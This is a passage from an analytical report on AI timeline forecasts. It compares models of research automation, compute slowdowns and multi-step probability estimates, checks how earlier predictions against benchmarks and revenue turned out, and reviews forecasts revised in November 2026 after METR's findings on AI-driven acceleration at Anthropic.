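Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher whose estimate of Anthropic's productivity appeared earlier, published a simplified version with eight parameters in February 2026. It makes the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never fully automates research and never develops better research judgement than people. Instead, AI takes over a growing fraction of the work, f, while human researchers concentrate on the rest. This multiplies their effective labour by ten when f is 90% and by a hundred when f is 99%, but compute still limits how much faster research becomes.

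Two of Kwa's parameters reflect the software gap: the effective compute at which half the work is automated, and how quickly automation spreads after that. Kwa models the spread with a logistic curve, so the ratio of automated to unautomated work rises as a power of effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises that ratio from 1 to 99. If the power were 1, this would take 99 times as much effective compute, or under two years at 15-fold annual growth. If it were 0.5, it would take nearly 10,000 times as much, or more than three years. Both powers are illustrative, and Kwa had little evidence for the real value because AI had not yet automated much research.

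His median date for 99% automation was late 2032, so even this cautious model predicts that AI will do almost all AI research within seven years. Much of the disagreement over short versus medium timelines is therefore about what happens in the last few per cent of the work.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Both models let research labour drive progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried the opposite assumption, that software progress depends only on experiment compute. They used the standard research equation from the economic models, with experiment compute as its sole input. Once growth settles down, software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Time horizons depend on effective compute, so

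growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute),

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth of compute would stretch a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months. A slowdown does double damage because it also slows the improvement of algorithms.

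The argument holds only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after they corrected for some models having too much or too little training data for their size. The largest models fell slightly below the line. For most of the models, the researchers inferred horizons from other benchmarks. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

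They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. Under this projection, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

Progress has so far sped up, contrary to the forecast of a delay. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly six times the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would reach a one-month horizon in autumn 2027. METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of tasks, so the recent trend isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, but a doubling time half as long as before is hard to reconcile with the model. It would mean that compute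 had begun growing twice as fast on a log scale, and METR ruled that out for training compute at Anthropic. Either experiment compute grew much faster than usual, or AI labour made a large contribution, which the model assumes it does not. The forecast could still be right if AI labour soon reaches its limits.

### Treating software as a separate hurdle

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

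| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms AGI needs | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies develop good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
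| Nor do delays caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Nor does war | 70% |
| Nor do pandemics | 90% |
| Nor does a severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%. Here software is something people either find or don't, which suits anyone who thinks AI lacks an idea. But software isn't what makes the answer so low. The two software conditions come to 24% together. If both were certain, the estimate would rise only to 1.7%. The conditions on running costs and chip production come to about 7%, so this is mainly a forecast that hardware will be too expensive and too scarce.

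Critics object that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to imagine a world in which five unlikely things have already happened and then judge the sixth. Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when people list many steps, give each a moderate probability, and get a tiny product. In a world that already has algorithms for AGI that learns faster than people, those algorithms may well be cheap to run, and investors would be desperate to build chips and robots for them. If this raised the probabilities for running costs, robots and chips to 50%, 80% and 80%, the total would be about 3%, seven times the original estimate, with no change to the software estimates. That is still low, mainly because the two software conditions have a combined probability of 24% and the last five, about regulation,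 war and other disruptions, have one of about 38%. The estimate also requires good, cheap robots, so it isn't a forecast for AI that only has to do office work.

Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and used to work at Epoch AI. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said he expected AI to be able to fully replace a remote worker in about 2045. He thinks AI still has to gain a series of abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting sensibly in unfamiliar situations. He argues that each earlier ability arrived after a very large increase in compute, and that limits on chip factories, electricity and the size of the economy won't allow many more such increases. He also doubts that automated researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, for the reasons given in the discussion of economic models above.

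This is one of the better arguments for a long delay because it explains how AI can excel at tests and still be far from doing a whole job. However, AI has recently improved rapidly at the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without the enormous increase in training compute that Erdil's argument implies it would need. He could reply that short freelance projects are the easy part of remote work.

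### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have long predicted that human-level AI is about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed. Twenty years is a convenient forecast for someone who thinks an important idea is missing but can't say which, because it is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to check soon.

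The newer models don't share that pattern. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 when the AI Futures Model came out. It moved to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 in August 2026. The date moved about two years earlier in eight months, so the time remaining fell by much more than the time that had passed. This doesn't make his forecasts right, but if they are wrong, that will be clear soon.

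Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, has scored the shorter-range predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
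| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks but badly on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on it. They did much worse on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but many would have guessed too low even with the correct one, about $6.4 billion. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to about $19 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

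Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did a similar check of *AI 2027* in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the scenario's Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and finds that its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes and a largest training run of around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Most of its political and cultural predictions did not.

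These forecasters expected fast progress. Todd compared a wider range in October 2026 and found that nearly all had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. It would have been quite accurate to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one, the Riemann hypothesis, less than two years later.

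### Where the errors came from

Compute has been the easiest input to predict. Three years in advance, Kokotajlo was about right on the size of the largest training run, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. None of the large errors described here came from underestimating the number of chips.

Software explains more of the errors. Cotra's assumption about algorithms was the main reason her date was too late. Todd says his forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he settled on a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Reasoning models account for much of the new trend, so his error was partly about software. He also made an easy arithmetical mistake by overlooking that, on the steep early part of a benchmark's curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going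 from 10% to 20%.

A forecast can underestimate AI revenue while overestimating capability. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Yet progress on the scenario's measures as a whole was behind schedule at the time. Customers were evidently willing to pay more than expected for less capable AI. A forecaster who judged capability by revenue would have concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario. Revenue still affects later progress because companies spend it on chips, so forecasters who underestimate it should eventually underestimate compute too.

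An accurate benchmark forecast is weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can predict the same scores for next year and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure most of what matters. Epoch AI gives the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil as an example. AI passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench in 2025, as forecasters predicted, but companies still needed their researchers, whose real projects are much larger and messier than the test.

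In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the same complaint about the forecasts, citing the company records described earlier. A model built on time horizons can predict them very well and still be wrong about when a company could do without its staff.

Forecasters whose group has repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would advance on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue have some reason to expect later milestones sooner as well. How much sooner depends on how closely those milestones follow progress on these measures.

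### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest recent change in published timelines. Five days after the report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of these forecasters, had given an even chance of one arriving before 2029. The update also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been 2035.

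Their main reason was that METR's estimates imply AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. The miss is telling because the model's builders had lowered their estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Those lower estimates were a large part of why the December 2025 model dated full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor. On that one measure, the speedup was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

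Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
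| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent, since most of them start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic or its staff supplied. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, several of the dates would be too early. If AI accounts for half of the increase instead of 80%, for example, the speed-up would be about 1.45×, which is closer to what the model predicted.

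The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from discarding the great majority of the model's runs and keeping the few that fit. This is sound if the model is basically right and one of its inputs was off. But if the acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the remaining runs match the number for the wrong reason, and their later predictions may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2× in May, the date moved later.

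Tadepalli, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion appeared earlier, at first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people are now revising their views too quickly. He thinks experiment compute probably drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate budget. If he is right, some of the gain that Lifland and colleagues credit to AI came from hardware and will continue only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips.

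He also points out that the report covers only AI research. In the AI Futures Model, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI takes a further increase in effective compute. People with long timelines usually dispute that step, because they expect AI to need data from law, medicine or management that AI research cannot generate. METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. This seems right, and it makes the forecast for TED-AI considerably weaker than the one for AI research.

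Others have moved in the same direction but less far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He attributes most of the change to people catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), says some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, and much of what METR relied on is still redacted.
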